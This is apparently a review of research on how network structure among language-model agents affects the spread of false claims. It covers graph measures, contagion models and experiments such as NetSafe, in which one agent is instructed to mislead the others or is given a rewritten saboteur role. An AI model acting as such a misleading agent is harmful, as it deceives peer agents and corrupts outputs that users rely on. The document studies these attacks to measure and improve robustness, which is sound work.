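# Network-science measures as predictors of misinformation spread among language-model agents

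## Graph measures, structure labels and models of spread

A multi-agent system of language models is a group of programs, called agents, that send text to one another while they work on a task or discuss a question. Each agent runs a model such as GPT or Gemini. It receives messages, may store earlier ones, and replies or acts. In many of these systems, an agent reads messages from only some of the others, and the pattern of who reads whom forms a network. If one agent holds a false claim, the network limits which other agents can encounter it, how soon, and from how many sources.

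Engineers usually describe the pattern of connections among agents with a structure label, such as chain, star, tree, hierarchy or complete network. Network science describes the same pattern with graph measures, which are numbers computed from its nodes and links. The question here is whether graph measures predict the spread of a false claim among agents better than structure labels do. Answering it requires exact definitions of the measures and a model of what an agent does when its neighbours repeat something, since a network that speeds one kind of spread can stop another.

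### How a claim passes between agents

Many experiments run in rounds. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), every agent first answers a question alone. In each later round, it reads the latest answers and reasons from the agents that send it messages, along with its own previous answer, and answers again.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and messages run only from A to B and from B to C. A answers yes and adds that the federal parliament sits there. B and C answer no. In the first round, B reads A's answer and reason and switches to yes, while C sees B's original no and stays at no. In the second round, C sees B's new answer and switches too. A's answer reached C through B, which took two rounds because A is two links away from C.

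An agent that holds the claim at the start, like A, is a seed, and the adoptions that follow from the seeds form a cascade. B may not switch. An agent's response function is the probability that it adopts or shares something, given how many of its contacts have done so, and the shape of this function strongly affects how the claim spreads.

Studies differ in what an agent reads. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, had randomly chosen agents reconsider a yes-or-no opinion one at a time. The prompt gave only the percentages of the agent's peers who agreed and disagreed. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told each agent how many of the accounts it follows had shared a post. An agent that declined to share it was asked again only when that number rose. Both studies track opinions or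 posts, whereas an agent in *NetSafe* passes on a falsehood with an argument for it, which is closer to misinformation in the ordinary sense.

### The measures, worked out for six agents

Each agent is a node, and each channel between two agents is a link. Links can be undirected, carrying messages both ways, or directed, carrying them one way. With directed links, a node has an in-degree (the number of links arriving) and an out-degree (the number leaving). With undirected links, it has a single degree, the number of other agents it is linked to. A hub is a node of unusually high degree. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. A network of n nodes can have up to n(n − 1)/2 undirected links, so six agents can have up to 15.

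The path length between two nodes is the fewest links on any route between them. The mean path length is the average over all pairs, and the diameter is the largest value. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* notes that a few authors use "diameter" for the average instead. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) notes that the diameter becomes infinite if any node has no route to the rest.

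A node's clustering is the fraction of its neighbour pairs that are linked. *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* gives the example of a node with six neighbours. Five of the 15 possible links among them exist, so the node's clustering is one third. A network's clustering is the average over its nodes, and a node with a single neighbour counts as zero in the figures below.

Centrality measures how important a node's position in a network is. Degree centrality counts a node's links. Betweenness centrality counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. Eigenvector centrality makes a node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to a high-scoring node adds more than a link to a low-scoring one. The same node can score low on one measure and high on another. For example, a node with only two links has low degree centrality, but its betweenness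 is very high if it is the only connection between two large groups.

The spectral radius, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where a link exists and a 0 elsewhere. In a simple model of spread, every agent holding a claim passes it along each of its links with a small probability β in each round. As long as few agents hold the claim, their expected number soon settles into growing by a factor of about 1 + βλ per round.

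Five arrangements of six agents show how the measures behave. In the wheel, a hub is linked to every agent in a ring of five.

| Graph | Links | Density | Diameter | Mean path length | Clustering | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 3 | 1.80 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain star | 5 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Wheel | 10 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 3.45 |
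| Complete network | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The wheel's five spokes and five rim links are 10 of the 15 possible links, a density of 0.67. Ten pairs of agents are one link apart, and the other five pairs, all non-adjacent rim agents, are two links apart, so the mean path length is (10 × 1 + 5 × 2)/15 = 1.33. A rim agent has three neighbours (the hub and the rim agent on each side), and two of the three possible links among them exist. The hub has five neighbours, and five of the ten possible links among them exist. Averaging these fractions over all six agents gives a clustering coefficient of (5 × 2/3 + 1/2)/6 = 0.64.

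For the spectral radius, give every rim agent the score r and the hub the score h. An eigenvalue λ has to satisfy the condition that λ times a node's score equals the sum of its neighbours' scores:

λr = 2r + h, and λh = 5r.

The first equation gives h = (λ − 2)r. Substituting this into the second gives λ² − 2λ − 5 = 0, whose positive solution is 1 + √6, or about 3.45. The hub's eigenvector centrality is therefore 1.45 times that of a rim agent. In a plain star, it is 2.24 times that of a leaf, and the hub's betweenness is 10 because the shortest path between each of the ten pairs of leaves passes through it. In the wheel, the hub's betweenness is only 2.5 because rim agents two steps apart have an equally short path along the rim.

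### What a label does not fix

First, a label such as "star" doesn't specify the number of agents. Stars of six and 100 agents both have a diameter of 2, but the larger star has a density of 0.02 rather than 0.33 and a spectral radius of √99, or 9.95, rather than 2.24. We therefore learn little about a star of 100 from how a false claim fared in a star of six.

The name of a structure can be ambiguous even when the network's size is given. Yu and colleagues report a "network efficiency" (the average over all pairs of one divided by the path length) of 0.833 for their six-agent star. A plain star, in which the five leaves are linked only to the hub, has an efficiency of (5 × 1 + 10 × 1/2)/15 = 0.667. Their network is actually a wheel, which also links the leaves in a ring and so has twice as many links and an efficiency of 0.833.

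A structure label also does not specify the position of the misinformed agent. Yu and colleagues give the agent spreading misinformation an eigenvector score of 0.544 in their star and 0.232 in their chain. When scores are scaled so that their squares sum to one, these are the values for the hub of a wheel and the end of a chain. Comparing their "star" with their "chain" therefore also compares a seed at the centre with a seed at the edge, and the two effects cannot be separated using the labels alone. There is good reason to think that position matters. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes agents running Gemini-3.5-Flash that formed their own network. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) spread faster and to a larger share of the agents when they came from central agents, while those from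 peripheral agents often went no further.

The direction of links is easier to overlook. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which follows errors through groups of five agents, the star has two-way links and the chain has one-way links. A claim that starts with the first agent in a one-way chain can reach everyone, but one that starts with the last can reach no one. The spectral radius also does badly here. It is zero for a one-way chain because no message returns to its sender, even though a claim can travel from one end to the other. For a two-way chain of five agents, it is 1.73. Anyone who uses the spectral radius or a structure label has to know which way the messages run.

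Finally, two agents in identical positions may give very different weight to what a particular neighbour sends. Network scientists represent this by putting a weight on every link, as *Understanding How Network Geometry Influences Diffusion Processes in Complex Networks* (2025) does. The opinion-averaging models discussed later, in connection with attackers, also depend on such weights. For language models, researchers have to measure the weights because a diagram of the system doesn't show them.

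### Simple contagion

The oldest models of spread come from the study of disease. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines a simple contagion as one in which the probability of infection is independent and identical across successive contacts. If that probability is P, an agent exposed to a claim E times will have adopted it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. For P = 0.2, this is 20% after one exposure and 49% after three. The probability is the same whether the three exposures came from three neighbours or from one neighbour repeating the claim.

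Under this rule, short paths and additional links help the claim spread. A hub is likely to pick it up early because it has many neighbours, and it then exposes many others. A long link provides a shortcut between otherwise distant parts of the network. Clustering mostly wastes exposures, since agents in a tight group keep exposing others that already hold the claim. Spread should therefore be fastest in networks with a large spectral radius and a short mean path length, and from seeds at hubs. Whether a claim takes off at all depends on an exact condition involving the spectral radius, which is covered in a later section. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) is among the works that apply such conditions to agents.

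### Complex contagion and thresholds

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, use the term complex contagion for spread that requires contact with two or more different sources, so repetition by a single source is not enough. A cold, by contrast, can spread through one contact. It is far from clear whether misinformation spreads as a complex contagion. In their own examples, people may pass on a catchy rumour the first time they hear it, but a bizarre urban legend may need several independent tellers before anyone finds it credible enough to repeat.

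*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) analyses the standard mathematical version, the threshold model. Each agent has a threshold φ between 0 and 1. It adopts once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have adopted, and it never goes back. An agent with k neighbours is "vulnerable" if one adopting neighbour is enough to make it adopt, which is the case when 1/k ≥ φ.

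In the six-agent graphs with φ = 0.4 and one seed, this rule spreads the claim to every agent in the chain and the ring from any starting point, because each agent has at most two neighbours and one adopter is at least half of them. The claim doesn't spread in the complete network, where one adopter is a fifth of each agent's neighbours, or in the wheel, where one adopter is a third of a rim agent's neighbours and a fifth of the hub's. In the star, a claim seeded at the hub reaches all five leaves in one round, but a claim seeded at a leaf doesn't spread, because that leaf is only a fifth of the hub's neighbours. The complete network and the wheel have the largest spectral radii of these graphs, so a simple contagion would grow fastest in them, but under this rule no single seed can start a cascade in either.

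Watts derived a condition for large random networks that determines whether a small seed can set off a cascade across a large part of the network. If p_k is the share of nodes with degree k and z is the mean degree, a randomly chosen link leads to a node of degree k with probability k·p_k/z. If that node is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. A large cascade is possible when the sum of k(k − 1)p_k/z over all vulnerable degrees exceeds 1. When the sum is below 1, the vulnerable nodes form isolated patches and the cascade dies out.

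This condition fails when the network has so few links that it falls into pieces, or so many that hardly any node is vulnerable. In Watts's simulations with φ = 0.18, where only nodes with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable, large cascades occurred when the mean degree was roughly between one and six. Near the lower limit, the best-connected nodes were far more likely than average ones to trigger a large cascade, but this advantage disappeared near the upper limit.

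The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that the two models conflict directly. In networks whose nodes all have about the same degree, z, an epidemic spreads widely if its transmission rate is above 1/z, while a threshold cascade spreads widely if the threshold is below 1/z. Adding links lowers 1/z, which helps the epidemic and hinders the cascade.

Watts's networks have almost no clustering, so they cannot show its effect. To study it, Centola and Macy used a ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and adopts once two of its neighbours have adopted. If two adjacent agents adopt, the next agent along is linked to both and adopts too, and the contagion spreads this way round the ring. The overlap between neighbourhoods, which is redundant for a simple contagion, supplies the second source. If one local link is replaced with a link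 to the far side of the ring, the agent there has only one adopting neighbour and does not adopt. A shortcut for this contagion requires three suitably placed links between the same two neighbourhoods, and in general *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links when adoption requires *a* sources.

They then simulated 40,000 nodes on a grid with eight neighbours each, gradually replacing local links with random ones. When a node needed two adopting neighbours before it adopted, cascades filled the network until about 10% of the links were random. Beyond that limit, they reached less than 1% of the network. When a node needed three, the limit was about 3%. Below these limits, a moderate number of random links sped up the cascade, so long links do not always hinder spread. In a clustered network with a few very large hubs, where nodes again needed two adopting neighbours, the limit dropped to about 0.1%. A hub that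 has adopted gives each of its neighbours only one source, so a neighbour that needs two must find the other elsewhere.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) raises a serious objection to this result. It reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that do not follow their threshold strictly, and recommends long links to anyone who wants to increase spread. Centola and Macy also tried probabilistic thresholds and still found random links harmful to spread, but in their version an adopter could drop out again. The effect of long links therefore seems to depend on the kind of noise as well as on the threshold.

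Researchers can measure how a language-model agent responds to its peers by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the answers, which is hard to do with people. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did this for opinions and found that the probability of an agent changing its opinion follows an S-shaped curve as more peers disagree, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The steep part came above 70% disagreement for Gemini 1.5 Flash and at 40–50% for GPT-4o-mini. Baumann and Starnini, using a small open model from Mistral, found that neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of contacts describes when an agent shares a post. When two of its ten contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 of 100 contacts, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94 depending on the post. The number of contacts needed for an agent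 to share also rose, from about six of 20 to between 12 and 18 of 152. Such agents fit neither textbook model well, so it is risky to decide in advance whether high clustering or a large spectral radius is dangerous.

### What it means to predict better

Researchers should prefer a graph measure to a label only if the measure correctly ranks networks that were not used to choose it and distinguishes between cases that share a label.

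The reason for the first demand is that a measure can easily fit a small set of graphs by chance. Five graphs can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings agree with the observed one on at least eight of the ten pairs of graphs. A measure with no connection to the spread would therefore agree this well about 12% of the time, and among ten such measures, if they were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is 71%. The measures also overlap: in the table above, mean path length and spectral radius rank the five graphs identically, so an experiment that only ranks these five cannot show which of the two is responsible.

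The networks of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert are a good test case for the second requirement, though they concern opinions rather than falsehoods. Eight of the ten networks have 100 agents with 19 links each, so they match in size, degree and density, but their diameters range from 2 to 7 and their clustering from 0.01 to 0.98. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert sort all ten into "efficient" and "inefficient" networks. In one experiment, 80% of the agents began with yes and 20% with no. The lattice, in which agents have links only to those nearby, is labelled "inefficient" and reached unanimity in all ten runs. The network with maximal clustering, also labelled "inefficient", never reached it, and neither did the complete network, which is labelled "efficient".

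The label fails here, but the obvious measures do little better. Another network has the same clustering as the lattice (0.73) but reached unanimity in only 40% of runs, and a third has the same diameter (6) but reached it in 50%. One of the listed measures, constraint (roughly, how far an agent's contacts are connected to each other), does separate the lattice, at 0.08, from the other four "inefficient" networks, at 0.14 to 0.20. But this match was found after the fact, and the complete network does not fit it, because it has the lowest constraint of all and never reached unanimity.

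The agents' response function seems to explain more than network structure does. On the question tested, half of the agents switched from yes to no once 55% of their peers disagreed, but switching from no to yes took 95%. In the complete network, every agent in the "no" minority saw about 80% disagreement and every agent in the "yes" majority saw about 20%. Neither level was enough to shift opinion, so the network stayed split. When the researchers reversed the starting shares, the "yes" minority faced 80% disagreement, well above 55%, and all ten networks reached unanimity in every run, most of them within four or five rounds. With the same networks and model, structure made a difference under the original starting shares but practically none under the reversed ones.

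This limits what any graph measure can predict alone. Baumann and Starnini derived the error that results from ignoring how an agent's response changes with its number of contacts, and showed that network statistics alone do not determine that error. A measure can still be useful if it ranks new networks correctly for a given kind of agent and content. The label it is compared with should include the same information, such as the number of agents, the direction of the links and the position of the seed. Otherwise, the measure may predict better only because it contains facts that anyone could have added to the label.

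## Workflow labels in experiments with faulty agents

Structure labels are practical because a designer has to choose a workflow before there is any graph to measure. An engineer can follow the instruction "put a supervisor over three workers", but "aim for a density of 0.5" leaves most of the system undecided. Experiments also support the use of labels, since groups with different labels differed greatly in how well they coped with a member that made mistakes.

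### The losses under each label

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts six existing multi-agent systems into three structures borrowed from management science. In the linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, work passes in one direction, for example from analyst to coder to tester. In the flat systems, Camel and SPP, agents talk back and forth without a leader. The hierarchical systems are MAD, in which a judge rules on a debate between two agents, and AgentVerse, whose team of four includes a planner, a solver and a critic.

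The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, using two methods. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that it kept doing its usual job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the second, the agent was unchanged, but a program altered its outgoing messages, by default putting errors in a fifth of the lines of each message. The other agents did not know that one was faulty. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers, all scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the points lost, averaged over tasks.

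| Model and type of fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The order is the same in every row, even though the labels are coarse. A stronger model didn't protect the linear systems. With rewritten roles, it made the saboteur more effective, because GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their harmful instructions as the conversation grew. With Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems again lost the least, but when messages were altered, the flat systems lost more than the linear ones (40.2 points against 35.1).

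These scores measure only the group's final output. An agent may have accepted an error that a later agent removed, so a small drop in score doesn't show that few agents accepted the error. *NetSafe*, by contrast, tracks every agent's answer.

### Why a supervisor might stop an error

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same subtask and can compare them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates the value of checking from the fact that an error reaches the final output only if it occurs and goes undetected. Suppose each of four workers errs with probability 0.1, and one undetected error makes the final output wrong. Without a check, the group's failure rate is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If a supervisor catches three quarters of the errors, the rate drops to 1 − 0.975⁴, or just under 10%. The calculation assumes that the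 workers err independently and that the supervisor adds no errors of its own.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a more tightly controlled comparison, which used the same prompts, tools and computing budget for every arrangement across 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. It estimated from transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. This "error amplification" was 17.2 for independent workers whose outputs an aggregator only joined together, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals, 5.1 for a hybrid, and 4.4 for workers under an orchestrator that checked their output.

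If we ignore direction, the arrangements with the highest and the lowest figure are the same graph, a star. They have the same degrees, path lengths, clustering and spectral radius, and no other measure of the undirected graph can distinguish them either. They differ in what the hub does with the messages it receives and in whether it sends anything back. The labels "independent" and "centralized" capture this difference, which is the strongest evidence for labels in these experiments.

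The practical difference is smaller than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest, because the groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Kim and colleagues also tried to replace the labels with measured quantities such as message density and redundancy. A regression on model capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36.0% of the variance in performance on held-out data. Adding the measured quantities raised this to 36.3%, and the full regression with interactions reached 37.3%. But each quantity has only one value per architecture, so it is little more than a numerical label, and none is a graph measure in the sense used here. Still, the full regression picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for guessing, so a label combined with facts about the task and the language model is a useful basis for choosing a design.

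The advantage of hierarchy has limits. In many agent trees, the workers handle different subtasks, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that branching provides no redundancy in this case.

The damage also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as the coder, a debater or the solver, and never the one that gave the final answer. When they altered the messages of AgentVerse's solver on the arithmetic task, its score fell from 28 to 20. The score fell to 14 when they also altered the critic's messages, and to 12 when they altered the planner's instead of the critic's. Rewriting the roles of the solver and planner, rather than altering their messages, lowered the score to 2. *From Spark to Fire* also found that errors spread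 much further from the leader of a star than from a worker. The figure of 5.5 points therefore applies to hierarchies in which the top agent is not faulty.

### What else changes with the label

Huang and colleagues ran each system with its own code and role descriptions, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effects of structure and prompts. They hoped that using two systems per structure would average out some of the difference. However, Self-collaboration and SPP handle only programming, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel is the only flat one.

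The labels look like weaker predictors on programming, where each label covers two systems. When the altered messages contained code with faulty logic, the hierarchical systems MAD and AgentVerse lost 8.5 and 23.2 points. MetaGPT, a linear system, also lost 23.2, and the other three systems lost between 30 and 36. The difference between the two hierarchical systems was therefore larger than the difference between the hierarchical and linear averages.

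With syntax errors, the ranking of the workflows changed. The linear pair lost 10.7 points on average, the hierarchical pair 12.2 and the flat pair 28.0. Self-collaboration, one of the linear pair, lost only 0.6 because it runs its code through an external compiler, which catches such mistakes. The label "linear" doesn't show that a system uses a compiler, which is neither an agent nor a link between agents.

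Some faults improved performance. In one Camel conversation, an agent noticed the planted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug that the agent had not mentioned. The researchers list improvements only in Camel, MAD and AgentVerse. These improvements reduce the average losses of the flat and hierarchical groups.

The clearest evidence that prompts matter is a test in which the researchers told every agent in Self-collaboration to check incoming messages for deliberate errors, without changing the graph or the label. The system's programming score was 76.2 without a faulty agent and 40.9 with altered messages, and the instruction brought it back to 72.0. When the fault came from a rewritten role instead, the instruction raised the score from 43.3 to 70.7. These gains of 27 to 31 points are larger than the 18-point difference between the linear and hierarchical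 averages. However, the instruction also warned the agents that a saboteur was present, and this information may not be available in a real system.

A small additional experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the graph. On 50 arithmetic questions, four agents in a star with a leader scored 36% without faults, and 30% and 28% under the two kinds of fault. Four agents in a complete network scored 28% without faults, and 20% and 16% with them. The star did better, but with so few questions, the drops amount to only three and four correct answers for the star and four and six for the complete network.

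Workflows with the same labels can rank differently in different studies. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages between agents on 100 tasks. Their flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Their flat workflow is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, with an extra link from the worker directly to the decision-maker. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the verifier, this link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the chain alone. When the request to the worker was lost, the workflows differed by at most 0.5 points, because there was no evidence to send by either route.

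The messages were faulty, but the agent was not misinformed. If the worker had been misinformed, both routes would have delivered the same falsehood. Still, a prediction based on one study's finding that hierarchies are more robust than flat groups would have been wrong in the other study.

### Removing links while the agents stay the same

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid much of this difficulty by changing the links between a fixed set of agents. Six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Messages ran one way and without loops, so each agent answered after those it listened to. The method is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what the group did with what it does after a single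 change:

1. Run the group on a question and record whether its final answer is right.
2. Force one agent to give a chosen output, keep the graph as it is, and run the group again.
3. Give that agent a score of 1 if the final answer has changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do this for the other agents, divide each score by the square root of the agent's degree, and average the results.

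For N agents with scores cᵢ and degrees dᵢ, the effect for the whole graph is (1/N) Σ cᵢ/√dᵢ. A high value means that one agent's output easily changes the group's decision.

To study errors, the researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly and made an agent give a wrong answer. They began with the full graph and removed random links until only a chain remained. The wrong answer's effect was greatest in the full graph and up to 19% lower in the chain. They then took 500 questions that the group had got wrong and gave one agent the correct answer. The correct answer's effect was smallest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the full graph. Denser graphs spread both wrong and correct answers more, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate density. A later section covers a formal version of this trade-off between reliability and contagion.

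Dividing by the square root of the degree understates these differences. In a full graph of six agents, every agent has degree 5, so the maximum effect is 1/√5, or 0.45, even if every intervention changes the answer. In a chain of six, the maximum is (2 × 1 + 4/√2)/6, or 0.80. If all positions are equally influential and the percentages are relative changes, one agent's error overturns the decision about 2.2 times as often in the full graph as in the chain, and one agent's correct answer does so about twice as often.

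The benefit of moderate density for accuracy is less certain. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o and no planted errors, a random graph averaged 85.3% over six benchmarks, a chain 84.5%, a tree 83.4% and a complete graph 82.2%. On MMLU, the random graph beat the chain by two questions out of 153. The tree did slightly worse than the chain, so this comparison gives no evidence that a hierarchical shape helps by itself.

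Shen and colleagues also report that sparse graphs, which resisted a wrong answer, did not resist an adversarial prompt put into one agent. Simple graphs such as the chain and the tree had substantial losses, of up to 11.8%. This result is hard to reconcile with their main finding, but the two tests also used different models and outcome measures, so the cause is unclear.

### Where density is a possible explanation

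| Comparison | Density | Could density explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph and chain, Shen and colleagues | 1 and 0.33 | Yes, but so could path length |
| Complete network and star, Huang and colleagues | 1 and 0.5 | Yes, but only the star has a leader |
| Flat and sequential, Zhou and colleagues | 0.67 and 0.5 | No, the benefit depends on where the additional link is |
| Independent and centralized, Kim and colleagues | Equal, ignoring direction | No |

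The main result of Huang and colleagues is harder to relate to density because they describe their structures in two ways. Formally, a linear system is a one-way path, a hierarchical one is a rooted tree and a flat one is a complete graph. A path and a tree with the same number of agents have equally many links, so density cannot explain why linear systems lost 23.7 points and hierarchical ones 5.5. A path also meets the formal definition of a rooted tree, so the worst-performing structure is a special case of the best-performing one. Their informal sketches are A→B→C for linear, A↔B↔C for flat and A→(B↔C) for hierarchical. If A sends messages to both B and C in the hierarchical sketch, it has four one-way links, as many as the flat sketch, while the linear one has two. Density could then explain why the linear systems did poorly, but not the gap between the flat and hierarchical ones.

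The link-removal experiment gives the best evidence that the graph's structure matters, since the agents and their roles stayed the same. It also covers graphs between the chain and the full network that have no usual name, where a number should be more useful than a label. Spectral radius cannot explain the result, because it is zero for every graph without loops. Path length remains a serious alternative to density, since removing links from a full graph also lengthens the routes between agents. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked whether marked pieces of information, not falsehoods, survived as agents passed them on. With GPT-4.1 mini, networks with direct routes preserved 96–100% of them, against 78% in a branching tree and 50% in a network whose branches converge. Losses like these at each step would reduce the spread of both errors and good answers along a chain, just as low density would.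 To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare graphs with the same number of links but different path lengths.

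## Five six-agent graphs with one misinforming agent

Shen and colleagues measured whether one wrong answer changed a group's decision, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how many of the other agents adopted it. *NetSafe*, the paper by Yu and colleagues, first appeared in October 2024, and a revised version was published in 2025 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They put one agent with instructions to mislead (the attacker) into each of five small networks and tracked the accuracy of the five honest agents over ten turns. They then compared how the networks ranked by accuracy with how they ranked on graph measures. This is an unusually direct test of whether such measures predict the spread of a falsehood, but the published correlations contain errors that change the result.

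### The update rule and the final accuracies

Every agent runs GPT-4o-mini and, after answering alone on the first turn, revises its answer on each of the nine later turns in the way described earlier. Agent *i* writes an answer *a*, its reasons *r* and a memory *m* of under 100 words, and its neighbours read only the answer and the reasons:

At turn t, the model generates agent i's (aᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ) from the question, the agent's own (aᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ) at turn t − 1, and (aⱼ, rⱼ) at turn t − 1 for every neighbour j.

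The rule has no threshold and no weights, so the language model alone determines how much each neighbour counts. The prompt tells honest agents to consider every view carefully and to change their answer if they find another agent's reasoning valid. The attacker receives a wrong answer and must present it as its own view and explain why agents that disagree are mistaken.

One published transcript, from a complete network with two attackers, concerns the statement that energy cannot be created or destroyed under the first law of thermodynamics. An attacker called the statement false because it doesn't mention that energy can change form. An honest agent had made the same point on its first turn while correctly answering "true". By the fourth turn, the honest agent had switched to "false", saying the statement was oversimplified, and it was still repeating the attacker's argument on the tenth.

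Despite its instructions, the attacker often abandoned the false answer, so it was not a committed agent in the sense of one that never updates. In the first version, Yu and colleagues report that its accuracy on factual questions rose by 36 points on the second turn, averaged over three of the networks, and settled near 50%, so by the end it was defending the false answer only about half the time.

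The questions were 153 statements of fact written by GPT-4o, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 multi-step school mathematics problems. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy on the last turn, averaged over three runs. The figures in brackets are the points lost relative to the same network without an attacker.

| Network | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
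| Chain | 84.2 (9.5) | 65.4 (0.4) | 83.7 (3.9) |
| Ring | 78.2 (13.7) | 61.4 (2.9) | 83.9 (4.9) |
| Binary tree | 75.0 (17.6) | 57.5 (5.4) | 83.0 (4.6) |
| "Star" (a wheel) | 66.8 (26.1) | 53.5 (13.1) | 84.8 (4.6) |
| Complete network | 80.4 (13.1) | 58.3 (5.5) | 85.8 (3.5) |

The researchers report a variance between runs of around 10⁻³. If this refers to accuracies written as fractions, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, and the standard error of a three-run average is about 1.8 points. Noise could then explain the whole ranking on mathematics, where the networks are within three points of each other, and the complete network's lead over the ring on facts. The 17-point gap between the chain and the "star" is much too large to be noise.

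### Links to the attacker and links between honest agents

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation. The complete network, which has every possible link, is a counterexample. It came second on facts, third on commonsense and first on mathematics. Ranking the five networks by number of links matches the results on facts for five of the ten pairs of networks and contradicts them for four, with one pair tied.

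Comparing the ring with the chain suggests why the claim failed. The ring is the chain with an added link between its two ends. The attacker is at one end, so this link gives it a second neighbour. Accuracy was 6.0 points lower in the ring than in the chain on facts, 3.9 points lower on commonsense, and about the same on mathematics. The agent at the far end of the chain, which becomes the attacker's neighbour in the ring, lost about 10 points.

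The attacker is linked to all five honest agents in both the wheel and the complete network, so the complete network's additional links only connect honest agents to one another. Accuracy was higher in the complete network, by 13.6 points on facts, 4.7 on commonsense and 1.1 on mathematics. Each honest agent reads the attacker's message in both networks, along with messages from two honest agents in the wheel and four in the complete network.

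The effect of a link therefore seems to depend on whom it connects. Density misses this because it counts every link equally. The same two differences appeared when GPT-4o-mini was replaced with Claude 3 Haiku, which was far easier to mislead. Final accuracy on facts was higher in the chain (28.6%) than in the ring (15.1%), and higher in the complete network (18.9%) than in the wheel (9.4%).

Honest neighbours protected agents less well against two attackers. Adding the second attacker cut the complete network's accuracy on facts by 22 points, the largest drop of any network, to 58.5%. That was close to the wheel's 57.0%, while the chain still scored 81.4%. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if one dissenting neighbour out of five is usually too few to change an agent's mind but two are often enough. Two attackers may also be more persuasive because they can support each other's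 arguments. The result for a single attacker may not carry over to other models and tasks, since *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, covered later, found more erroneous adoption in a complete network of six than in a ring.

### Three static measures

Yu and colleagues call their graph measures "static" because they can compute them without running any agents.

Network efficiency, the average of one divided by the path length, ignores the attacker. The second measure is the attacker's eigenvector centrality.

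The researchers devised the third measure, attack path vulnerability. It is the share of shortest paths between agents that contain a link leading out of the attacker, so it counts paths that start at or pass through the attacker, but not those that end there. In a chain with the attacker at one end, only the five paths that start at the attacker count. There are 30 paths in total (15 pairs, two directions each), so the value is 5/30, or 0.167. In the binary tree, the attacker is at the root, with three agents on one side and two on the other. Five paths start at the root and 12 pass through it (3 × 2 pairs, two directions each), so the value is 17/30, or 0.567.

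| Network | Links | Attacker's position | Efficiency | Attacker's centrality | Path vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 0.580 | 0.232 | 0.167 |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| Binary tree | 5 | Root | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.567 |
| "Star" | 10 | Hub | 0.833 | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| Complete network | 15 | Any | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.167 |

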